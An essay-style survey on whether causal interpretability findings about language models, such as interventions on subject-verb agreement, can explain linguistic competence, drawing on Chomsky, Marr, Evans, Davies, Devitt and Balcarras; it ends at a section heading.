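# Can Causal Findings About the Insides of Language Models Explain Linguistic Competence?

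## The question and the concepts it needs

Linguistic competence is a speaker's knowledge of the grammar of a language. English speakers show some of this knowledge when they say "The key to the cabinets is on the table" and avoid "The key to the cabinets are on the table," which is ungrammatical even though the noun right before the verb is plural. Linguists explain the right choice by a rule that the verb agrees in number with its subject. The subject here is the whole phrase headed by "key," whatever other nouns it contains.

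Language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually produce the right verb here too. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, explain this differently. They look for the internal states that lead to "is", change them, and check whether the output becomes "are". This gives a causal account of one model, and nothing in it obviously requires the word "subject". Could such an account ever be the kind of explanation the linguist offers?

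The fullest recent argument on this question appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints a long "target article" together with replies from other researchers. In the target article, *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that language models bear on linguistic theory but do not replace it, and they count causal experiments on the models' insides among the promising evidence. The twenty-five commentaries ranged from flatly denying that the models matter to linguistics to complaining that the article undersells interpretability. Futrell and Mahowald replied in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026).

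### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky defined competence as the speaker-hearer's knowledge of the language, and performance as the use of the language in actual situations. Performance depends on memory and attention as well as competence, and it often includes mistakes, false starts and changes of plan. It would directly reflect competence only for an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and never gets distracted. Chomsky made that ideal speaker the primary concern of linguistic theory.

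In linguistics, a grammar is a description of this competence. Chomsky asked that it be generative, meaning that its rules are fully explicit and assign a structure to each of infinitely many sentences without relying on the reader's judgment. In the example, "the key to the cabinets" is one noun phrase directly under the sentence, and "the cabinets" is a smaller phrase inside it. The verb agrees with the higher phrase. The same rule covers "The keys to the ornate Victorian cabinet are" and sentences that nobody has yet uttered, and this generality gives it much of its value as an explanation.

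Chomsky insisted that a generative grammar is not a model of a speaker or hearer. When a linguist derives a sentence from the rules, the derivation doesn't describe the steps by which anyone produces it, which are a matter for the theory of performance. But he also wrote that every speaker has "mastered and internalized" a generative grammar, and that a reasonable model of language use would contain it as a basic component. He was therefore claiming more than that speakers' behaviour fits the rules. A cyclist's turn also fits equations, but the cyclist has never learned them (the comparison comes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*).

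People sometimes say "The key to the cabinets are". In *Broken Agreement*, Bock and Miller (1991) played recorded sentence openings to 40 students, who had to repeat each one and finish the sentence as fast as they could. The 32 test items included "The key to the cabinets". Of 1,280 completions, 63 had a verb of the wrong number. Fifty of these errors were among the 320 completions in which a plural noun followed a singular head noun, as in the example, a rate of nearly one in six. The true rate is higher, because many completions used past-tense verbs that do not mark number. The reverse pattern, "The keys to the cabinet", produced only 7 errors. Making the phrase longer, with "ornate Victorian cabinets", made no difference, as short and long openings each produced 25 errors.

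This asymmetry illustrates how one can infer competence from performance. It suggests that the students who said "are" had trouble applying a rule they knew, rather than following a different rule that ties the verb to the nearest noun. A nearest-noun rule should cause as much trouble after "The keys to the cabinet" as after "The key to the cabinets", but the two did not cause equal trouble. Bock and Miller had said in advance that such an asymmetry would count against treating the errors as a dialect or an alternative rule. The rule the speakers know therefore keeps its place in the theory, despite a failure rate that would count against most laws of nature.

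### Marr's levels

Many writers on this topic describe the contrast between the linguist and the interpretability researcher in terms taken from David Marr, who studied vision. Marr held that fully understanding any information-processing system requires answering questions at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The top level, which he called computational, concerns what the machine computes and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because shoppers expect the total to be the same whatever the order of the goods, and expect to pay nothing if they buy nothing. The middle level concerns representation and algorithm. The register might use decimal digits and carry from right to left, or it might work in binary. The bottom level concerns the physical machinery. The levels constrain one another only loosely. For example, a child with a pencil can carry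 digits by the same procedure as a machine made of transistors.

Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said that Chomsky's competence theory of English syntax was exactly what he himself meant by a computational theory. On that reading, the agreement rule belongs at Marr's top level, while findings about a network's internal states start near the bottom and may reach the middle. The opening question then becomes whether facts from the lower levels can explain anything at the top.

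*Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a post on a philosophy blog, calls Marr's distinction a mess and denies that it is the same as Chomsky's. One difference is that competence in Chomsky's sense is knowledge that the speaker has, whereas anything that reliably gives the right totals performs addition in Marr's sense, whether or not it contains anything one would call knowledge of arithmetic. Showing that a network fits a computational-level description of agreement would therefore not settle whether it has the competence.

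Marr himself thought that only some problems have a clean theory, one that can be stated apart from any procedure for solving them. Others are solved by many processes at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". His candidate was protein folding, where many small influences matter and any simplification leaves out something decisive. He suspected that English grammar might also be of this kind, in which case an abstract theory of syntax "may be an illusion", a good approximation to a set of processes that are all the theory there is. Findings about those processes would then replace the grammar rather than explain it. Marr added that one can never be sure, since failure to find a clean theory does not show that none exists. Futrell and Mahowald expect the insides of networks to be messy but keep the grammar anyway, as what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a real pattern.

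### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to assign a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. After "The key to the cabinets", it assigns a probability to "is", to "are", and to every other item in its vocabulary.

A language model can give an ungrammatical string a higher probability than a grammatical one. Futrell and Mahowald give the example of GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, which assigns "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2<sup>−49</sup> and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2<sup>−55</sup>. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more likely because its words are more common. Researchers therefore compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after the same words, so that only the grammar of the verb differs. Simple counts of word sequences will not pass this test unless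 the sequences are at least five words long, because any shorter sequence ending in the verb leaves out "key".

GPT-2 passes this test most of the time. In the results that Futrell and Mahowald present, it always gave the grammatical verb the higher probability after plural subjects, and did so 79% of the time after singular ones. People scored 85% on the same test. Most of the students' errors also came after singular subjects.

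Such failures are harder to interpret than they seem. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) observes that language models have trouble with agreement in structures that are also hard for people, and takes this as a possible sign that the models rely on specific patterns or surface heuristics instead of a general rule. When students fail in the same places, psychologists attribute the errors to performance and still credit the students with knowing the rule. Researchers disagree about whether a network has any competence distinct from its performance. Right and wrong answers are poor evidence for settling that question, which is one good reason to study the network's internals.

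### Hidden states

A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes how much information these vectors can hold. In Word2Vec, an early system with one fixed vector per word, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "queen". The step from the vector for "walk" to the vector for "walked" is also parallel to the step from "swim" to "swam", so a grammatical feature such as tense can be a direction in the vector space.

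A fixed vector for a word cannot reflect its context. Nearly all current models are Transformers, which pass each word's vector through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes the vector using the surrounding text. The list of numbers at a given layer and word position is called a hidden state, or activation. In models that predict the next word, the prediction comes from the last hidden state at the final position. After "The key to the cabinets", the model therefore computes the verb at "cabinets", but the verb must agree in number with "key", three words earlier. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, so they are a natural place to look for the mechanism behind agreement. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces agreement through the Pythia family of models, using "The key to the cabinet" as its example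 sentence. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) looks for the heads that matter to agreement in several languages and examines whether they are the same.

No one should expect to find a single number in the state that means "plural". Take a made-up network whose states have just two numbers:

| Word | State | Second minus first | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| key | (2, 1) | −1 | 3 |
| keys | (1, 2) | +1 | 3 |
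| cabinet | (4, 3) | −1 | 7 |
| cabinets | (3, 4) | +1 | 7 |

Neither number alone separates singular from plural. The first is 2 or 4 for the singulars and 1 or 3 for the plurals, so no single cut-off divides them, and the same is true of the second. The difference between the two numbers gives grammatical number perfectly, and their sum gives the noun. In a distributed representation like this one, a pattern over several units carries the information, and each unit also helps carry other information. Real states have many more numbers, and their patterns are seldom this simple.

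### Reading a state and changing it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the made-up network has the number of "key" available. One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and learns to output "singular" or "plural". It would quickly find the difference between the two numbers. This would show that the information is present in the state, but not that the network uses it. A probe would do just as well at telling "key" from "cabinet" by the sum even if the part of the network that sets the verb never used the sum.

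That requires intervening, which means setting the state to a chosen value and seeing what follows. Changing (2, 1) to (1, 2) makes "key" plural while keeping the noun the same. If "are" then becomes more likely than "is", the network was using the difference. The choice of what to change matters because changing only the first number gives (1, 1), which stands for no word in the table, and the network's response will be hard to interpret.

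*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) includes a small experiment on subject-verb agreement, which found that a network does not always use the information a probe can read from it. A two-layer Transformer learned template sentences with one subject and up to three distracting phrases before the verb. Across four training runs, it chose the right verb more than 99% of the time, however many distractors there were. A probe could read the subject's number from the network's states almost perfectly, in both familiar and unfamiliar sentences. In familiar sentences, a probe could also read the number of distractors to some degree, though the network did not rely on that count to choose the verb. In unfamiliar sentences, the probe's estimates of the count were worse than uninformed guesses. Cutting the one link through which the verb's position draws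 on the subject's position reduced accuracy to about 50%, which is chance, in three of the four runs. This is a toy network on toy sentences, and a large model may well spread the work over many links, but the experiment clearly shows why a successful probe is weak evidence about causes.

### Three claims

Say that a team has done all this for a large model. It has found the state that carries the number of "key", changed it, and seen "is" give way to "are". People might conclude any of the following, and discussions of the subject often slide from one to another:

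- The finding explains the model's behaviour.
- The finding shows that the model has grammatical competence.
- The finding reveals something about the competence of human speakers.

The claim about behaviour is the least demanding, and interventions support it directly, at least for the kind of sentence tested. It can be true of a very crude mechanism. A network that simply gives the verb the number of the first noun in the string would get "The key to the cabinets is" right, and intervening on the state that stores that noun's number would have the predicted effect every time. But if "In this ancient kingdom" came before "the keys to the cabinet", the same network would wrongly produce "is". *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studies agreement in models from GPT-2 up to one with 32 billion parameters. Its 1,200 prompts include openings like this, along with scrambled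 strings such as "There key near the boxes", meant to defeat shortcuts based on word position.

To support the claim about competence, the state would have to determine the verb's form as the subject does under the linguist's rule, wherever that rule applies. The rule implies that swapping "key" for "keys" changes the verb and swapping "cabinets" for "cabinet" does not, and an intervention tests the same kind of claim inside the network. But the rule also distinguishes correct sentences from incorrect ones, which a causal account alone does not do. When a network produces "The key to the cabinets are", its states explain that output as well as they would have explained "is". A causal finding becomes an explanation of the linguist's kind only if it also identifies which part of the process implements the rule and which part interfered with it.

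The claim about people needs still more support, because on Marr's scheme two systems can compute the same thing by different steps. Several commentators challenged Futrell and Mahowald on this point. The target article lists causal studies of number agreement and other constructions in networks, then calls the mechanisms "strong hypotheses" about how the human brain represents syntax. Networks are a reasonable source of hypotheses, but testing them takes evidence from people, such as the pattern in the agreement errors that Bock and Miller collected.

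## What a claim of competence says about a system's insides

Most linguists take a claim of grammatical competence to be about a system's insides as well as its behaviour, but philosophers have long disagreed about how much it implies about those insides. If having a grammar means storing its rules and looking them up, then we should be able to find the agreement rule stored somewhere in the network of any language model that has it. If it means only that the network's parts divide up the work as the grammar does, a well-chosen intervention could show this. If grammars describe languages and not minds, as some philosophers hold, findings about a model's circuits could not confirm or refute a grammar.

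### Rules that a system consults

Chomsky often wrote as if speakers had the rules of their language stored inside them. He held that "knowing a language involves internal representation of a generative procedure", and when critics objected to "know" he offered the technical verb "cognize". In his chapter of Barber's *Epistemology of Language* (2003), the philosopher Michael Devitt calls this view the Representational Thesis. It holds that speakers have an unconscious attitude much like belief toward the rules of their grammar, and that they derive their judgments about sentences from those rules. Devitt sees no evidence for it.

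The thesis is that a grammar governs speech as a program governs a computer, where the program is stored in memory as data and the processor reads and carries out its instructions one at a time. But a machine can follow rules without storing them. A mechanical calculator, for example, adds correctly because of how its wheels engage. Stabler (1983), in *How are grammars represented?*, argued that linguists had no good evidence for the thesis, and that it wasn't supported by their usual appeals to explanations of how people understand sentences, the formal properties of the rules, and how children acquire language. He thought the theory of computation counted against the thesis, because it suggests how a system could have linguistic abilities without explicitly representing any rules.

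A language model is a poor candidate for the Representational Thesis. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how each layer transforms the hidden states, and a standard Transformer has no separate store of rules for the rest of the network to read. The closest a model would come to consulting a grammar is using a textbook pasted into its prompt, but it doesn't need a textbook to produce "is" after "The key to the cabinets". A researcher who counts only a consulted grammar as a grammar could probably deny that models have one without running an experiment.

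Psychologists once tried to test something close to the program picture in people. In the grammars of the early 1960s, a linguist derived a passive or negative sentence from a simpler structure by rules called transformations. According to the derivational theory of complexity, speakers go through these derivations too, so each extra transformation should take more effort. Early experiments by George Miller and his colleagues supported the theory. People took extra time to turn a sentence into its passive or its negative, and the delays roughly added up when they had to do both. Later results contradicted it. For example, people did not find "The boy was hit" harder than "The boy was hit by someone", even though the shorter sentence needed an extra transformation to delete "by someone". Jerry Fodor, Thomas Bever and Merrill Garrett reviewed the experiments in 1974 and concluded that the theory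 had failed. Linguists were meanwhile dropping many of the transformations anyway.

One could conclude that speakers have no such grammar, or one could reject the assumption that each rule takes its own slice of time. In a system that does several things at once, applying more rules need not take longer. Berwick and Weinberg, replying to Stabler, held that a grammar can limit which parsers (systems that work out the structure of incoming sentences) are possible even if its rules do not map directly onto parsing steps. They described a range of relations between grammar and parser, and in the loosest the two agree only in their inputs and outputs. Processing time would be an even worse guide in a Transformer, which passes every word through the same number of layers however complicated the sentence.

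*Psychological and Computational Models of Sentence Processing*, a post on a philosophy blog, describes a middle ground between consulting a grammar and merely behaving in line with it. In this middle case, which the post calls embodying a grammar, the system's causal structure contains the rules without storing them as data, and each rule has its own mechanism, which operates wherever that rule applies. The post also distinguishes two things that people mean when they call grammar psychologically real. One is that a listener builds a representation of a sentence's structure, which lasts for milliseconds. The other is that the rules themselves are standing features of the listener. According to the post, there is good evidence for the short-lived representations. For instance, brain recordings show a distinctive response to ungrammatical phrases, and speakers tend to reuse sentence structures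 that they have just heard or produced. But the post concludes that there is no decisive reason to think that the brain stores the standing rules as data instead of embodying them.

The hidden state that carries the number of "key" exists only while the model processes that sentence. Replacing it with the state for "keys" shows how the network uses its representation of one noun. The rule, if the network has one, lies in how the weights treat any such state. To test for the rule, a researcher has to check that the same components respond in the same way across many nouns and sentences, or else change the weights.

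### Evans's hundred sentences

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a way for a theory to describe a speaker's insides without anyone consulting the theory. His example concerned meaning, but the reasoning also applies to syntax. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains Evans's proposal in detail before arguing against it.

Suppose a language has ten names (*a*, *b*, *c*, ...) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H*, ...). Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are a hundred sentences. The name *a* stands for John, and *F* applies to bald people. One theory of this language is a list of a hundred axioms, each giving the condition under which one sentence is true. For example, the axiom for *Fa* is that *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald.

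Another theory has twenty-one axioms. Ten specify what each name stands for, ten specify what something must be like for each predicate to apply to it, and the last specifies that a sentence is true if and only if the thing named satisfies the predicate. For example, the axiom for *a* (it stands for John) and the axiom for *F* (it applies to bald people), together with the last axiom, imply that *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald. The list states this directly. The two theories agree on all hundred sentences, so asking speakers what the sentences mean cannot decide between them.

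Evans proposed reading each theory as a claim about causes. The list then implies that a speaker has a hundred separate states, each causing the speaker to understand one sentence. The compositional theory implies twenty states, one for each word. Two of these states help explain the speaker's reaction to any one sentence, and each state helps explain the reactions to ten sentences.

The sentences can be arranged in a grid, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. A list speaker who loses one state loses one sentence, while a compositional speaker who loses the state for *a* loses a whole row of ten. If the compositional speaker also loses the state for *F*, the total is nineteen, because *Fa* is in both the row and the column. Learning should differ too. A compositional speaker who has met *a* with other predicates and *F* with other names should understand *Fa* on first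 hearing, whereas a list speaker has to learn it separately. Evans thought that evidence from learning, and from loss through forgetting, disease or injury, would count strongly for one theory over the other, and that a good enough account of the brain would be decisive.

This is a test by intervention, although Evans had to rely on naturally occurring injuries. An injury removes a component, and the theories predict that the speaker will lose different sentences as a result. With a language model, a researcher can remove a component deliberately, see which sentences are affected, restore it and try another. Suppose a network had learned separately that "key" goes with "is", that "keys" goes with "are", and so on for every noun. Interfering with one of these associations would leave the rest alone. In a network that embodied the linguist's rule, the number of every subject would pass through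 some common mechanism, and interfering with that mechanism would change the verb after "key", "dog" and "idea" alike.

Evans called this state tacit knowledge, but he did not think it was a kind of belief. Wright retells his comparison with a rat that has learned to avoid a poison. A person who believes that a substance is poisonous may avoid it, keep it from the children, slip it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance. The rat only avoids it, and calling its state a belief adds nothing. A speaker's grasp of the axiom for *a* likewise has only one use, which is to help the speaker work out what sentences containing *a* mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a fuller list of differences, drawn from Martin Davies: people cannot bring tacit knowledge to consciousness, they need not have the concepts a theorist would use to state it, and it does not combine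 with the other things they know. This makes the question easier to answer for language models, because we can credit a network with tacit knowledge of agreement without showing that it has beliefs or could say what a subject is.

### When a list breaks like a grammar

Davies found a counterexample to the test, which *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), another philosophy blog post, describes. In it, a speaker really does have the list, with its hundred entries stored in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. The cells need two kinds of nutrient to keep working, and the supply happens to follow the rows and columns of the grid. When part of the supply fails, the speaker loses every sentence containing *a*, just as the compositional theory predicts, even though the speaker has only a list. Davies argued that this happens because the supply does not depend on the information in the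 cells.

This example should worry interpretability researchers, who often switch off a component to see what breaks. Suppose switching off one attention head ruins agreement for every noun. The head might carry the subject's number to the verb, or it might provide something the rest of the network needs to choose any verb at all, in which case it resembles the nutrient.

Davies's remedy was to look at how speakers revise what they know as well as how they lose it. A compositional speaker who learns that *a* stands for Harry and not for John can correct ten sentences with one change, while the list speaker has to change ten entries, however the nutrients reach them. Revision can even distinguish theories that differ by a single axiom. A theory can omit the twenty-first axiom if the rule of combination is written into each of the ten predicate axioms. The axiom for *F* then becomes "for any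 name, the sentence made of *F* and that name is true if and only if the thing named is bald". Here is what changing one axiom does in each case.

| Theory | Number of axioms | Sentences that one change affects |
|---|---|---|
| List | 100 | 1 |
| Compositional | 21 | 10 for a name or predicate, 100 for the rule of combination |
| Compositional, rule written into the predicates | 20 | 10 |

Davies's 1987 article on this question is subtitled "Can a 5% difference matter?" For networks, the difference matters quite a lot. A network might use a common mechanism for the number of each noun but still handle agreement separately for each verb, once for "is" and "are" and again for "has" and "have". Changing the number of "key" would shift all these verbs at once whether the network had one general rule of agreement or a separate rule for each verb, so this experiment could not distinguish the two.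 A researcher would have to alter the step that joins noun to verb and see whether one alteration disturbs all the verbs or only some.

The blog post also raises two objections to revision. The first is that someone might devise a nutrient story for revision as well, and the second is that a pattern of causes, however neat, may not amount to knowledge of any kind. The second may be right, but it concerns the word "knowledge" more than what happens inside the system. The first seems weaker when the intervention is precise. Suppose one change turns every subject from singular to plural, keeps each noun the same otherwise, and has the right effect on verbs across many sentence structures. A component with all these effects does the job that a representation of number is supposed to do, and calling it a nutrient seems to add nothing.

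Wright raises a more awkward problem. Even if the evidence favours twenty states, we could keep the list and add the causal hypothesis that one state plays a part in the speaker's understanding of every sentence containing *a*. This would fit all the data on learning and loss without saying that any state is about John. In support, Wright notes that Evans gave twenty states for twenty-one axioms because his account of the words already ensures that the speaker combines them properly. But the theory still needs its axiom of combination, so its axioms must do something besides describe the speaker's states.

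An interpretability researcher could do the same with agreement, and report which state changes which verbs without mentioning subjects. Wright suggests a way to bring the theory's vocabulary back in, using the example of homing pigeons. To explain how pigeons find their way home, one would first work out what information a device would need for the task and how it could use that information, and then find out how the bird embodies such a device. Describing the mechanism in terms of information is justified because it explains why the mechanism gets the bird home. Wright adds that the bird's internal states need not match the items of information one to one. Similarly, using "subject" in the account of a network would be justified if it explained why this arrangement of causes yields grammatical sentences, including sentences the researcher hasn't tried yet.

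In 1986 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke made a related proposal, a "level 1.5" between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels. A description at this level specifies what information a system draws on in computing its function. Both of Evans's theories give the same function for the hundred sentences, but only a compositional speaker draws on the information that *a* stands for John. Many different procedures could draw on that information, so level 1.5 does not specify the steps. For agreement, this standard requires that the number of the subject's head noun affect the verb because the network uses it as the subject's number. The network might keep track of the subject as it reads from left to right, or look back for it just before the verb. A researcher could find that the network draws on the information in the rule without knowing which of these procedures it uses.

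### Tacit knowledge in neural networks

Davies asked in 1990 whether neural networks could have tacit knowledge in this sense, and concluded that networks with distributed representations could not. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that today's language models can, if we relax one of Davies's conditions.

Davies set three conditions. First, the system's inputs and outputs must stand for something, as words do. Second, wherever a group of inputs and outputs shares a pattern, the system must have "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" for the whole group. Davies called this causal systematicity, and it generalises Evans's requirement. Budding illustrates it with a network that completes prompts about tourist attractions. If the network is systematic, one process leads from every prompt about the Eiffel Tower to "Paris", and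 another from every prompt about the Brandenburg Gate to "Berlin". A network that had memorised each prompt separately might give the same answers without being systematic. Third, the inputs in a group must share a property that activates the shared mechanism. Davies called this syntactic structure, but he meant a physical property of the input, unrelated to grammar.

He thought that networks fail the last condition. In a network with distributed representations, "coffee" may produce one pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and a somewhat different one in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns share no property, nothing ensures that they trigger the same mechanism, so the network lacks causal systematicity. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes a view of networks that fits this argument. On that view, a competence theory describes an idealised part of what the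 network does, but no knowledge of the theory, even tacit, explains why the network does it.

Budding replies that the patterns need not share an identical property, as long as the network gives similar inputs similar vectors, so that the same process handles them. The evidence comes from experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), who corrupted a model's activations until it no longer completed a factual sentence correctly, then restored them piece by piece to find which ones brought the answer back. This pointed to certain components in the middle layers. The researchers then rewrote weights in one of these components so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to paraphrases of the sentence and mostly did not affect other facts, which is roughly what one would expect if the component were a causal common factor.

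Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Editing a perfect common factor would change the model's response to every paraphrase of a fact and leave all other facts unchanged, but the real edits missed some paraphrases and changed some other facts. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the method for finding the component may not find the place that matters. All of this evidence concerns facts about towers and cities, whereas a rule of grammar has to cover nouns that have nothing else in common.

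For grammar, closeness looks like the wrong substitute for Davies's condition. In the made-up network of the previous section, the state for "key", (2, 1), lies about 1.4 from the state for "keys", (1, 2), and about 2.8 from the state for "cabinet", (4, 3). A mechanism that treated nearby states alike would group "key" with its plural before grouping it with another singular noun. But for all the singular nouns, the second number minus the first is −1. This is an identical property of different patterns, which Davies said distributed representations lack. So a network could meet his original condition for number, provided that it marks number in the same way for every noun and in every context. Experiments can find out whether real models do so, and how exactly.

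### Rules of the language and rules of the mind

Evans and Davies assume that a grammar, if true, is true of something inside the speaker. Devitt rejects this assumption, using the example of a blacksmith. A theory of horseshoes describes pieces of iron with a certain shape and holes for nails. A theory of the blacksmith's skill describes something in the blacksmith's mind or body, and would look nothing like the theory of horseshoes. Devitt thinks a grammar is like the theory of horseshoes, because it describes the sentences that competent speakers produce. We need a further, psychological assumption to draw conclusions about what is inside the speakers.

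Unlike horseshoes, sentences are defined by rules, which makes the two theories easy to confuse. Rules also define chess moves. A player has to move a bishop diagonally, but it doesn't follow that she reasons from "this is a bishop" to "this moves diagonally" whenever she picks one up. Devitt therefore distinguishes structure rules, which define the products, from processing rules, which govern how someone makes them. A rule can be both, but he describes a machine in which no rule is. The machine derives formulas of formal logic from other formulas. Every string it prints obeys the formation rules, which define which strings of symbols count as formulas, but the machine never applies those rules. Instead, it applies rules of inference to get from one formula to the next.

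People can know one set of rules without knowing the other, as with the bee's dance. A bee returning from a distant food source dances on the honeycomb, and the angle between its waggling run and the vertical equals the angle between the directions of the food and the sun. Scientists worked out this code long ago, but when Devitt wrote, they still did not know how the bee produces the dance.

On Devitt's view, no discovery about a model's circuits could show that the linguist's rule of agreement is wrong, because the rule is about English. But he leaves open whether a structure rule is also a processing rule, and we can investigate that in language models. His logic machine makes it easy to imagine that the answer is no. A network might produce grammatical verbs almost every time through a process in which nothing corresponds to the subject. Interventions on that network would explain its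 behaviour completely and show that the rule of agreement is not part of the explanation.

In *Linguistic Explanation and ‘Psychological Reality’*, Peter Slezak argues that Devitt misreads Chomsky by taking him to hold that a representation is about something, as a picture is. According to Slezak, Chomsky has explicitly rejected this notion of representation. Slezak offers Descartes's account of vision as a better model for a theory of competence. Descartes proposed that people judge an object's distance from the separation and direction of their two eyes, by something like a surveyor's triangulation. He called this a simple act of imagination that implicitly contains the reasoning. People looking at a tree don't do trigonometry in the ordinary sense, but the geometry still describes what their visual system works out. Slezak reads a grammar in the same way, as a mathematical account of what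 speakers unconsciously know, and they can know it without having access to the linguist's theory.

Slezak also discusses Devitt's remark that if one could look into the brain and simply see whether it contained representations, as one can with a book, the matter would be settled. He thinks this reflects the mistake of treating knowledge as a kind of seeing. Research on language models supports him here, because researchers who can inspect every weight in a model still disagree about what it represents. But his criticism doesn't refute Devitt's distinction. Geometry describes how the distance to the tree depends on the angles, and it would do so even if people judged distance by the blur of the background. To show that the visual system triangulates, one has to interfere with the angles and see whether the judgments change. One needs the same kind of test to show that a speaker's mind uses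 a particular grammar rather than another that gives the same results.

### Many grammars for one mechanism

Balcarras (2023) argues in *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar* that if knowing a grammar means having states with the right causes and effects, no facts about the mechanism could settle which grammar a system knows.

Balcarras starts by making the Chomskyan view more explicit than its defenders usually do. On this view, a complete psychological theory of speakers would include the claim that if someone knows a grammar, this knowledge normally enables hearing a sentence to cause an interpretation of it, with the structure, sound and meaning that the grammar assigns. Knowing the grammar is then standing in whatever relation to it plays this causal role. Balcarras suggests that the relation is computational, meaning that some system in the speaker's brain implements the grammar.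 He then argues that anyone who meets these conditions for one grammar also meets them for many others that assign different structures, sounds and meanings to expressions.

Two different grammars can fit everything that actually happens in a speaker. In an example modelled on older puzzles about rule-following, one grammar agrees with the usual one on every sentence of up to a million words and reverses the agreement rule after that. No speaker will ever get that far, so everything that happens in her fits both grammars. The psychological theory doesn't settle whether she would follow the usual rule if she had enough time and memory, because its term "normally" allows for those limits without specifying what would happen if they were lifted. The same problem arises for GPT-2, which can take in only 1,024 word pieces at once and has no behaviour beyond that.

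Balcarras challenges the idea that the grammar a person knows fixes what her words mean and how her sentences are built. If she meets the conditions for knowing many grammars that disagree on these matters, her knowledge can't fix them. He sees two ways to respond. One is to give up the idea that knowledge of grammar fixes these things, which he prefers but doesn't claim to have established. The other is to say that knowledge of grammar is something over and above causes and effects. The second would be a problem for interpretability, because interventions reveal only causes and effects and so couldn't be used to find competence in any system.

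Chomsky answered the general worry by arguing that if neuroscientists found mechanisms that correspond to the principles of one grammar but not to those of an equivalent one, they could infer that the speaker knows the first. Balcarras agrees that finding out which mental states depend on which brain states takes evidence, but he objects that this doesn't explain what the correspondence consists in.

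Evans and Davies do explain it, at least in part. If each rule needs its own mechanism, the million-word grammar has a problem, because its extra clause requires a mechanism that keeps count and reverses the verb at the right moment, and the speaker has no such mechanism. A researcher can, in principle, check a network for one. This reply doesn't rule out every rival grammar. Two grammars could have equally many rules, connected in the same way, and differ only in what their parts are supposed to stand for. Both would pass a test that looks only at how the parts are connected. Researchers who look for algorithms in networks face a similar difficulty, because more than one algorithm may fit the same network.

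It may also be possible to accept Balcarras's conclusion and still explain why a model writes "is" after "The key to the cabinets", since that doesn't require saying which complete grammar the model has. Suppose that every grammar that fits the mechanism makes the verb depend on the number of the head noun, "key", and not on that of the nearest noun, "cabinets". Then interventions can establish that dependence, and it can help explain the choice of verb, whatever else the grammars disagree about. Chomsky wanted much more than this from the knowledge of grammar. Balcarras confines the argument to ordinary adult speakers of human languages, and he allows that a Martian might speak a language without knowing any grammar for it. A language model could be in the same position, even if its output matched that of people who do know a grammar.

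## How interventions find the parts of a network that handle agreement

We can show that the verb in "The key to the cabinets is" depends on "key" and not on "cabinets" by changing the number of each noun in turn and seeing which change affects the verb, without looking inside the network. By the standard of the philosopher James Woodward, this already gives a causal explanation. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward holds that one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second, provided that the intervention has no other way of affecting it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, for example, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. On his account, explaining an outcome means saying how it would have differed if its causes had been different, and the linguist's rule that a verb agrees with its subject does this for every noun in the sentence.

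Findings about the network's insides have to add something to this, and they can add a mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) follows the philosophy of science in defining a mechanism as parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce the phenomenon. Here the phenomenon is the choice of verb. The parts might be attention heads or single neurons, and the organisation is the route by which the number of "key" gets to the place where the model computes the verb. By Woodward's test, a component is not in the mechanism if no change to it would ever change the verb, even if a probe can read number from it accurately.

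Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that knowing how a system is organised helps when it receives inputs that nobody has tested. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it, a mistake that ordinary testing had not led anyone to expect. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and lets them predict how CLIP will treat other labelled objects. An account of agreement should likewise let researchers predict which verb form a model will choose in sentences they haven't tried.

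An explanation can predict a model's verb forms correctly and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. They hold that a model's behaviour on a given range of inputs has one ideal explanation, which researchers try to approximate. Williams and colleagues disagree and think that a network can have several good decompositions, useful for different purposes, just as biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the true level. The studies of agreement below divide networks into neurons, heads, directions and learned features, and so far they give no reason to think that only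 one of these divisions is correct.

### Ablation, patching and the size of an effect

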